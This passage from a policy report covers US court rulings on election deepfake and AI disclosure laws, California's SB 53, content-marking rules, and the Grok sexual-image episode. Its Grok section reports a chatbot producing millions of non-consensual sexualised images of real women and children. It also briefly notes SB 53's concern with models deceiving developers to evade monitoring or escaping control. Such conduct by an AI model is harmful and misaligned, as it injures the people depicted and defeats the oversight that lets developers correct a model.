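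The first law, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes how it worked. When somebody reported a deceptive fake, the platform had to reply within 36 hours. If the law covered the content, the platform had to remove or label it within 72 hours of the report. Platforms had to remove content mainly in the 120 days before an election, and earlier in the campaign a label was enough. They also had to look for substantially similar copies of anything they had removed.

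Deciding what the law covered was hard. It protected candidates for federal and state office from fakes likely to harm their reputation or chances of winning, but other elected officials only from fakes likely to undermine confidence in an election result. A platform could have left up the video of the mayor promising to close a hospital, but would have had to remove the same video of a candidate for governor. A moderator would also have needed to know whether the candidate had made the promise. The trial court counted at least 866 candidates for 2026, and X says it received about 224 million user reports worldwide in the first half of 2024.

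Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to order a platform to remove or label a post, but the law gave nobody a way to challenge a wrongful removal. As in India, a cautious platform would remove doubtful posts. Leaving one up was less risky than in India, because the platform could face a lawsuit and a court order but would not lose its general immunity.

### Why Section 230 defeated the platform law

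Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against AB 2655 from the bench on 5 August 2025. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) quotes him as saying that "the entire statute is preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it. The court's formal ruling, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), is based on Section 230, which bars states from treating a platform as the publisher of what others post.

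Mendez reasoned that choosing whether to take a post down is a publisher's decision, so penalizing a platform for the wrong choice treats it as a publisher. He thought adding a label was similar to editing because it changes how the post appears. The reporting system depended on these two duties, so it was invalid too. On this reasoning, a state could not save such a law by making the label smaller or more accurate, because the obstacle is Section 230, which only Congress can change.

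The judge barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble but did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. The state agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce it against any service that Section 230 protects.

California appealed on 19 September 2025. It argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no editorial choice about covered content and only requires them to obey the law. X replies that Section 230 prevents states from replacing a platform's editorial choices with their own. It adds that every statute imposes a duty to obey the law, so California's argument would remove almost all of the section's immunity. X's argument seems stronger under the appeals court's earlier decisions, which treat removing other people's posts as typical publishing activity. A California senate committee predicted this challenge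 before the bill passed.

The two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. By August the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case history listed no ruling on AB 2655 and no appeal briefs on the second law, AB 2839. If California wins, the platforms can still return to their First Amendment claims.

### Why the law on speakers failed

AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content. It covered realistic fakes of candidates that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of election officials, ballots or voting machines that might falsely undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

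Mendez ruled on this law in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California on 29 August 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). He found that it discriminated by content, because it singled out speech about elections, and by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not equally false ones that helped. He also found that it discriminated between speakers, because candidates could publish fakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer, and broadcasters had lighter duties than ordinary users. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny.

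According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, the state argued that deepfakes of this kind are lies that cause specific, tangible harm and so fall outside the First Amendment. Judge Mendez found the law much broader than the existing First Amendment exceptions. Defamation law generally lets only the injured person sue, while AB 2839 let almost anyone sue over harm that was merely likely. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and suffered a loss, but AB 2839 required neither. California also had existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright that real victims could use.

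The law was also too vague. Mendez gave the example of a fake in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's supporters and alienate other voters, so nobody could reliably say in advance whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody that had started the dispute broke the law, so a comedian could hardly be expected to know.

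### Why a label on parody was unconstitutional

AB 2839 exempted satire and parody only if they carried a notice that someone had manipulated the content "for purposes of satire or parody". California argued that genuine parody does not look authentic and so would not need the exemption. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. The law also did not require anyone to have been fooled. A careful satirist would therefore have added the notice to avoid a lawsuit.

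The notice was compelled speech, and Mendez applied strict scrutiny to it even though the words were true. He rejected California's request for the more lenient test that courts apply to campaign finance disclosures, because satirists work in a creative setting where every added word changes the work. He concluded that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". Under the law's text-size rules, the notice would also have filled the whole screen in many videos.

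California then suggested deleting the size rule and keeping the rest of the exemption. Mendez thought this would create a different problem, because the state would require labels on jokes but not on more harmful, deliberately deceptive fakes. AB 2839 contained a clause meant to preserve its valid parts if a court struck down others, but he found no part worth preserving. A similar clause in a bundled law would be more likely to save the chapter on testing models, which would not share these defects.

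The ruling leaves open whether every AI label on political content is unconstitutional, because Mendez was not considering a small, neutral notice on all realistic fakes. But he applied strict scrutiny to compelled statements outside commercial speech generally, so a state that wanted such a notice would need good evidence that it works. The AI Act's lighter rule for satire would address the objection to the label's size, but it would still compel speech.

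### Montana's narrower law

Montana's SB 25, *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025), avoids several of California's mistakes. It exempts satire without requiring a label and does not hold online services responsible for what others post. Only candidates and their parties can sue, and they must prove their case by clear and convincing evidence.

In the 60 days before voting begins, Montana's law lets campaigns and political groups distribute a deepfake of a candidate only if they add a notice that AI has significantly edited it and that it "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". On a video, the notice must stay readable throughout and occupy at least 4% of the picture's height, or about 43 pixels on a standard high-definition screen. That is far less intrusive than a notice that fills the screen, but unlike the EU's icon, Montana's notice makes speakers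 describe their own advertisement as deceptive. Lutey (2026), in *Federal Judge Blocks Montana’s AI Campaign Ad Law*, reports that the challengers' lawyer thinks the wording is meant to make AI not worth using.

The challenge came from Accountability in State Government, a conservative political committee, and Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator who runs its advertising. Before the June 2026 primary, the committee sent mailers with AI-altered pictures of three Republicans holding pride flags. All three complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who decided in August that the mailers were satire. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* reports that Bartel kept the case going because this decision did not cover future mailers, including one that showed a Democratic legislator picking a cowboy's pocket.

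The satire exemption worked, but only after an investigation that lasted into the summer. The uncertainty during that time was serious because of the possible penalties. A first violation leads to civil penalties, a second can bring six months in jail, and a third two years in prison.

On 16 September Judge Susan Watters ordered the state not to enforce SB 25 against Bartel and the committee while the case continues. The law's definition of a deepfake covers AI content made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". Watters found that the law probably discriminates by viewpoint, because this definition treats "identically deceptive media differently" depending on whether the message harms or helps a candidate.

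Montana replied that the law's words about deceiving a voter also cover flattering fakes. They do, but a hostile fake can qualify through intent to injure reputation alone, so the two kinds still face different tests. The legislature could fix this by deleting the words about reputation, but the law would still target speech about candidates and so would probably still face strict scrutiny.

Her reasoning creates a difficulty for legislators. Limiting a law to deepfakes that cause harm usually makes it easier to justify, but when the harm is damage to a politician's reputation, the limit also makes the law target criticism. Other harms, such as tricking people out of voting, don't have this effect because they can happen whichever candidate the message favours.

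Watters limited her order to the plaintiffs. Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* explains that she relied on *Trump v. CASA*, a recent Supreme Court decision against injunctions that protect people outside a case. Everyone else in Montana remained subject to SB 25 in the weeks before the November election. The California order on AB 2839 likewise protects only the named plaintiffs. A speaker who can't afford a lawyer may therefore still obey a law that a judge has found unconstitutional.

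### Hawaii, Minnesota and New Mexico

Hawaii's law, Act 191, failed for similar reasons. On 30 January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park found that it restricted protected political speech and discriminated by content and speaker, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026). She permanently barred the state from enforcing it. Hawaii settled in May and paid more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at ADF. The risk of paying such fees may deter other states from defending weak laws.

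Minnesota's 2023 law, which remains enforceable, makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes of candidates near an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused a request from Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court thought her request could not be urgent because she had waited until 16 months after the law passed.

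X also failed to stop the law. In December 2025 a judge found that X had not shown the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, the company had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent the law requires. X mostly leaves users to correct one another and is indifferent to why they post.

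Neither decision means that Minnesota's law complies with the First Amendment. The law has criminal penalties, and its reference to injuring a candidate resembles the wording that was a problem for Montana's law. A satirist who sued promptly and could show a real threat of prosecution might get a different result.

The Babylon Bee sued New Mexico in August 2026 over a law that relies on disclosure. The case could be more informative for other states than another challenge to a ban, because many legislators see labels as the moderate option. State senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored Montana's law, defended it by saying it "just requires disclosure".

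The laws that failed in California, Hawaii and Montana all depended on what a message was about. California and Hawaii also gave different speakers different duties, and California and Montana treated hostile fakes more severely than flattering ones. California's two laws also relied on predictions of electoral harm that neither platforms nor speakers could make reliably. Many laws elsewhere may remain in force simply because no court has ruled on them. Montana's SB 25 failed despite bipartisan support. A Democrat sponsored it, a Republican governor signed it, and Republicans filed the complaints that led to the lawsuit.

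### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 elections for Congress, according to a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, that Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that the count found less than about $63,000 in 2024. Some of the increase could reflect better detection, although AI video also became much cheaper and more convincing in those two years. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about 90% of the ads.

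By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them carried no disclosure of this, Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

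These figures show that voluntary disclosure is uncommon when money and votes are at stake, but not that 70% of the advertisers broke the law. SB 25, for example, would not require a notice on an AI-made picture of an empty factory, because the picture doesn't depict a candidate or party. The court rulings are unlikely to explain most of the missing labels, since the orders in Montana and California protected so few people. A law that required disclosure could burden Republican advertising more than Democratic advertising, at least while Republicans use AI so much more. Officials enforcing it would need precise rules to avoid suspicion of bias.

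### Whether a correction can arrive in time

Supporters of these laws argue that voters have an interest in not being deceived, and that a voter who believes a fake can't take the vote back. In 2024 a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. According to Hansen's *Political complaints pointing to new AI law dropped*, Ellis argues that realistic AI makes such deception increasingly hard to recognise. California's expert told Mendez that political deepfakes stay in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter.

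Mendez accepted much of this, finding that deepfakes put elections at risk and that California had a compelling interest in acting. But strict scrutiny also required the state to show that less restrictive methods would fail, and he found that it had not explored them properly. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to X's Community Notes and its chatbot Grok as ways to correct falsehoods on a large scale. The state could also pay for public education or encourage fact-checking.

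This answer is stronger as law than as a prediction of how voters behave. A note on X doesn't help someone who gets a robocall or a paper mailer, and a candidate can't rebut a fake that appears the night before an election. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, a warning only partly undid the effect of a fake. This weakens the case for relying on corrections, but also the case for mandatory labels, which are warnings too.

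The argument about time is strongest in the last few days of a campaign. It does much less to justify the 120 days for which AB 2655 could require removal, or Montana's 60 days, which end only when voting begins. A candidate has time to answer a fake that appears two months before the election. The argument also applies to misleading clips made without AI. X's brief describes a real clip of JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, that his opponents posted with the end of his sentence cut off. He seems to concede that Republicans are anti-union, but in the missing part he excluded himself and Donald Trump. The edit could mislead voters as effectively as a deepfake, yet it is unclear whether AB 2655 covered it.

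### Laws that might survive

Mendez suggested several narrower laws in his order. A state could prohibit false speech that actually interferes with voting, or that coerces or intimidates voters. It could also prohibit provably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Officials can check such statements against the public record without judging anyone's politics, and the ban could apply whether or not the speaker used AI. It would cover a fake message saying that election day had moved to Wednesday, or a forged video of an official announcing that a polling station had closed.

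The mayor's video would not fall under such a law, because its false claim is about a hospital, not voting. For such fakes, a state could let the person shown bring a fast civil claim modelled on defamation. The claimant would have to prove that the speaker knew the video was false, meant viewers to take it as real, and caused actual harm. Satire would need no label. Only people who suffered harm could sue, as Mendez also suggested. Even an expedited case might not finish before the vote. A court would also have to be very cautious about ordering removal before a full hearing, since that could silence a truthful speaker at the most important moment.

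A general disclosure rule is the most uncertain option. A state could improve the rule's chances by limiting it to paid campaign advertisements with realistic AI depictions of candidates, treating flattering and hostile depictions alike, and exempting satire completely. The notice could be as short as "AI-altered", in text no larger than the line that says who paid. The state could then argue more plausibly for the lenient test that courts apply to campaign disclosures. Strict scrutiny might still apply under Mendez's reasoning, and the state would then have to show that a notice this small helps voters.

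## Disclosure laws for AI developers and platforms in California and New York

California's failed election laws dictated how speakers and platforms should treat particular political messages. Most of the state's other AI laws require companies to disclose facts about their own products, which American courts allow more readily. California also has separate statutes on catastrophic risk from frontier models (SB 53) and on the origin of images, video and audio (the AI Transparency Act). New York likewise has separate laws on frontier models (the RAISE Act) and on how platforms report their moderation.

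### Safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

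These developers must manage "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A deepfake that swung an election would not count. The EU's code treats mass manipulation as a safety risk, but SB 53 does not require developers to assess how well a model persuades voters.

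The definition also excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form. This gives developers less reason to make their chatbots refuse questions about how anthrax spreads, since that information is in any textbook.

Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous abilities, what protections it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years.

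SB 53 doesn't set standards for what these documents must contain, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own framework, but can't seek a penalty because the framework is too weak. This keeps officials from dictating a model's behaviour, but makes the law somewhat less effective at protecting safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators had earlier removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. California adopted two laws on AI auditing in 2026 that may partly fill the gap, described in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next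 Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most incidents count only if they cause harm, but a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts even without harm if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymised annual summary.

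SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a serious catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or a responsible colleague. This protects speech, but only for employees who work on the risk of safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections.

### Hidden marks in images, video and audio

The AI Transparency Act began as SB 942 in 2024. An amendment, AB 853, delayed its start to 2 August 2026, and another, SB 1000, rewrote much of it with immediate effect on 30 September. Under the final text, published by CalMatters (2026), makers of generative AI systems that the public can use in California must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems create or alter, as far as technically feasible. Text and minor changes such as cropping, resizing or colour correction need no mark.

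The mark must state the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free public tool for checking files or web links, or direct users to another company's tool that meets the same requirements. The tool must not reveal personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed.

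CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) sets out further duties for platforms, download sites and device makers. Platforms here include social media, file-sharing services, search engines, and messaging services that can reach more than 100 people at once.

| From | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI providers (until 30 September, only those with more than 1 million monthly users) | Add hidden marks and offer a free verification tool |
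| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect provenance data in standard formats, show users what it reveals about the content's origin, and not knowingly remove it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | In new devices, add a hidden record of the device and the time by default |

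The original Act also required providers to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that duty. Its author argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The experiments on readers give this worry some support. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, replied that a visible label is still the easiest way for a consumer to learn where content came from. From 2027, the platforms will have to give consumers that information.

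The committee's analysis describes California's plan as labelling all AI content "fake" and much real content "real", but the marks record only which tool made or altered a file. The description shows how easily people confuse where a file came from with whether it is true. The analysis also warns that someone can run a genuine photograph through an AI system and get back an unaltered copy with an AI mark. A politician's supporters could use this to discredit real footage.

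California still requires a visible notice in commercial advertising, where compelled speech is easiest to defend. From January 2027, advertisements that prominently feature an AI-made performer who does not depict a real, identifiable person must disclose that the performer is AI-made, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

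Ending the million-user threshold closes an obvious gap for small image generators, but it also requires a student who puts a simple one online to add marks and supply a verification tool. The penalty is $5,000 for each day of violation, or $150,000 for a 30-day month. The ban on hosting systems that add no marks raises a separate free-expression concern, because it limits who can distribute software, and American courts have sometimes treated source code as speech.

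The unique identifier resembles the content number that China requires, but California protects anonymity much more. Providers may not require users to give personal information to access a generator beyond what the Act strictly requires, whereas Chinese providers must verify their users' identities. A company that keeps account records might still be able to link an identifier to a customer, and the Act does not expressly forbid this.

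Disability Rights California pointed out that some people who cannot speak use an AI voice, and that a mark on its output could present their own words as synthetic or reveal that they have a disability. Legislators exempted assistive technology until 2029. After that, its output must carry a mark that identifies the system as assistive. This mark makes clear that the words may be the person's own, but it reveals the disability more directly.

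### Two courts on the same moderation reports

California's AB 587 of 2022 and New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act of 2024 both require social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year. A company must say whether its terms of service define hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. It must also describe how it moderates such content and report how many posts it flagged and acted on. Neither law requires a platform to adopt any of these categories or remove any post. Companies can face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day for errors and omissions, though New York gives them 30 days to make corrections.

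X challenged both laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California's category reports probably violate the First Amendment. The judges found that the reports make a company reveal its "policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*). They therefore treated the reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, which the reports probably failed because California had not tailored them narrowly to its stated aim of transparency.

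On 26 August 2026 Judge John Cronan dismissed X's case against New York. He reasoned that moderation rules are part of the bargain between a platform and its users, so a report on them is commercial speech. According to Mondaq, he compared such reports to the calorie counts that restaurants must put on menus. A restaurant chooses what to cook, but the calorie count is still a fact. Similarly, X's policy on hate speech may be controversial, but its existence and wording are not. Cronan therefore applied the lighter *Zauderer* test for factual disclosures, which the law passed.

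The two courts disagree about what a company does when it fills in the form. Suppose a platform bans false voting dates but never uses the word "misinformation". If it reports that it has a misinformation policy, it accepts the state's name for its rule. If it reports that it has none, readers may think it allows such posts. The Ninth Circuit's concern is convincing in this case, because the company has to take a position on what the word covers. Cronan's reasoning works better for a platform whose terms already define misinformation, since it only has to copy them. The comparison with menus is also slightly flawed, because scientists agree on what a calorie is and there is no such agreement about misinformation.

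X is likely to appeal, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has already considered a related state law on hateful conduct online in *Volokh v. James*. The judges said they would apply *Zauderer* and uphold that law on one reading but find it unconstitutional on another. New York's highest court has since chosen a reading that will probably save the law, according to *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct* (Mann and Polster, 2026). Small differences in what a company must say can evidently decide these cases.

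### xAI and the law on training data

A third Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, such as where the data came from and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague.

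Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of the decision by Judge Jesus Bernal, who refused in March 2026 to block the law. Bernal found that the training-data summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before asking it about an illness. xAI claimed that California was targeting training data to change the views xAI's models express, but Bernal saw nothing in the statute to support this.

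California won only narrowly. Bernal doubted that *Zauderer* reaches far beyond misleading advertisements, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech. Under this test, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Evidence at trial could still show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

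xAI's trade-secret claim is hard to assess while it is unclear how much detail the law requires. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would expose anything valuable.

The Ninth Circuit is considering xAI's appeal. California argues that the law covers "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public.

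### Which duties are most exposed

The hidden marks are similar to calorie counts. The provider discloses which system made a file and when, and anyone with the right tool can check this. The marks, like the EU's, don't change the user's message. A company could still object that a mark inside a private picture has little to do with selling anything, but it would struggle to argue that the date or version number is controversial.

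SB 53's frameworks are more exposed to a free-speech challenge because they contain judgements as well as facts. A developer must explain how it decides which abilities could cause a catastrophe, and AI researchers disagree sharply on that question. The state also chooses the category that developers must address, as California did with misinformation in AB 587. Under AB 587, a platform could report that it had no definition of misinformation, but under SB 53 a large developer must write a framework for catastrophic risk even if it doesn't believe the risk is real.

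The duty to justify changes may be the hardest part to defend in court. Cronan upheld New York's law partly because it requires companies to disclose their existing policies but not the reasons behind them. SB 53 requires a developer to give reasons whenever it materially changes its framework. AB 2013 comes close to doing the same, since one of its twelve topics covers why a developer cleaned or modified its data. A company that filtered out racist posts would have to explain a choice that some customers would call political.

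Even so, the frameworks look safer than the moderation reports. SB 53 defines catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of damage, which leaves less room for political disagreement than a term like "extremism" does. The frameworks concern risks from the developer's own product, unlike the moderation reports, which concern how a company treats other people's lawful speech. SB 53 also regulates conduct, because developers must follow their frameworks as well as publish them.

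Incident reports describe specific events, so they are more factual than frameworks. Because they are confidential, though, California could not easily defend them as consumer information. It would have to compare them to the accident reports that governments require in other dangerous industries.

Platforms could also challenge AB 853 under Section 230. Judge Mendez held that California's election law conflicted with Section 230 partly because adding a label to a user's post resembles editing it. AB 853 similarly makes platforms display information about individual posts, and it forbids them to remove provenance data. The state can answer that the platform only passes on a record already in the file and never has to judge the content. That difference is real, but a court that followed Judge Mendez's reasoning closely might not accept it. The New York reports avoid this problem because they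 describe policies and totals, not individual posts.

### Whether facts can still put pressure on speech

A law that requires only accurate statements can still affect what platforms remove. Once a company has to publish how many posts it flagged as misinformation and how many people saw them, journalists, advertisers and officials can ask why it did not remove more. Fortune (2025) reported that X described New York's law as an attempt to "eliminate" speech the state disliked. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported X in California, warned in *Ninth Circuit Holds California Law Likely Violates Social Media Platforms’ Free-Speech Rights* (2024) that upholding AB 587 would leave "no logical limit" to government intrusion into social media.

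New York answered that users need this information to choose a platform, and Cronan agreed. He thought X was speculating when it predicted that users' speech would suffer. He also thought a state may hope that better-informed customers will behave differently, as long as it leaves the decision to them. Any useful disclosure may embarrass someone, and a customer who leaves X because of its hate speech policy is exercising their own freedom.

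This reply deals well with pressure from customers, but less well with pressure from officials. The reports go to an elected attorney general, who can sue over omissions and misrepresentations. An attorney general who dislikes a platform's moderation could dispute how it classified certain posts. At $15,000 a day, a single disputed entry could in theory cost about $2.7 million over six months. Rather than risk that, a company might prefer to moderate as the attorney general seems to want.

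A narrower law could keep most of the benefit by requiring each platform to publish its rules in its own words and count removals under its own headings. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether California may require companies to submit their terms of service and describe how they enforce them, as long as the law doesn't name particular categories. Goldman, a law professor who has long criticised such laws, thinks that even a duty to post terms of service has serious constitutional defects. But the narrower law would at least stop the state from choosing which opinions platforms must report on.

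SB 53 could put the same pressure on AI models, though probably to a lesser extent. A developer that publishes its test results on biological weapons may make its model refuse more science questions to avoid bad publicity. The exclusion for publicly available information limits this incentive, and developers do not have to mention politics anywhere in the framework.

### How far the xAI appeal could reach

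The xAI appeal could affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act even though it concerns neither. Sokhansanj notes that the RAISE Act also contains disclosure duties that may require sensitive commercial information. xAI wants courts to limit *Zauderer* to preventing deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Neither a safety framework nor a hidden mark in a video does either. If the Ninth Circuit accepted that limit, California would lose its easiest defence of its safety disclosure and labelling rules, even where the disclosures are factual.

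Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the fate of disclosure laws depends largely on the level of scrutiny courts apply. Strict scrutiny could endanger almost any disclosure law. Intermediate scrutiny would let many survive, but companies would have a better chance of getting them suspended during a case, and new models could come out in the meantime. The relaxed test that California wants would protect most of them. Lawyers and campaigners on California's side expect xAI to lose, but believe a win would have very large consequences.

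A ruling for xAI on other grounds would do less damage to other disclosure laws. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, so a decision that AB 2013 takes property without payment would not easily extend to SB 53. A finding that "high-level summary" is too vague would affect only laws with similarly loose wording.

Putting California's rules in separate statutes therefore protects them only partly. If a court struck down AB 2013, the safety duties and the requirement for hidden marks would remain in force, and SB 53 has a clause to preserve its valid parts. But lower courts in the western states would have to apply the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to the next law a company challenged. A broad ruling on a summary of training data could then weaken the duty to publish a plan for preventing a cyberattack, even though the two are in different acts.

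## Sexual deepfakes, Grok and fast removal duties

Laws against sexual deepfakes of real people go further than requiring disclosure, because a label does not help a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude picture of her. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, where it could alter a photograph at a user's request and publish the result. Sexual deepfakes became an urgent issue after late December 2025, when users began asking Grok on a huge scale to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses.

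Musk's companies ran both the model that made the images and the platform that spread them, so questions about model safeguards and platform duties arose together. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* points out that regulators had not previously held social networks responsible for unlawful material their users posted, but Grok published its output directly on X. Section 230's protection for other people's posts may not cover images that a platform's own chatbot makes.

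### How many images Grok made

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. It used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to classify each image as sexual or not. Staff then checked a selection by hand.

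The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, reached a higher figure, partly because it also counted men and children. It sampled 20,000 images at random and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days is about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 of these showed children.

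The sample is large enough that the 65% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point either way. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images. A bigger problem is that "sexualised" covers much more than most laws prohibit.

CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The Guardian reported on a smaller study, in which a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The research group AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them politicians, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*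 (2026).

### What X changed and what regulators could reach

X first limited image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. That reduced the number of users but did not change what a subscriber could ask for. In mid-January the company also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. But Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people.

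Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It could not investigate xAI because the Act limits its power over illegal images that standalone chatbots create, as Ofcom explained in February (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). Ofcom could therefore examine whether X had controlled the spread of the images, but not whether xAI should have released a model that made them so easily.

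The gap comes from how the Act defines a service. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that an AI image that a user shares counts as that user's content, like any other post. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it interacts only with its user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography.

Digital Policy Alert records that in February Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts. On 14 October, after X had fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children seeing pornography, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It is still examining whether X met its duties on illegal content, and had reached no findings by then. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Musk accused Britain of looking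 for an excuse to censor. That accusation is weaker here than in disputes over misinformation, because Ofcom can decide this case without judging anyone's opinions.

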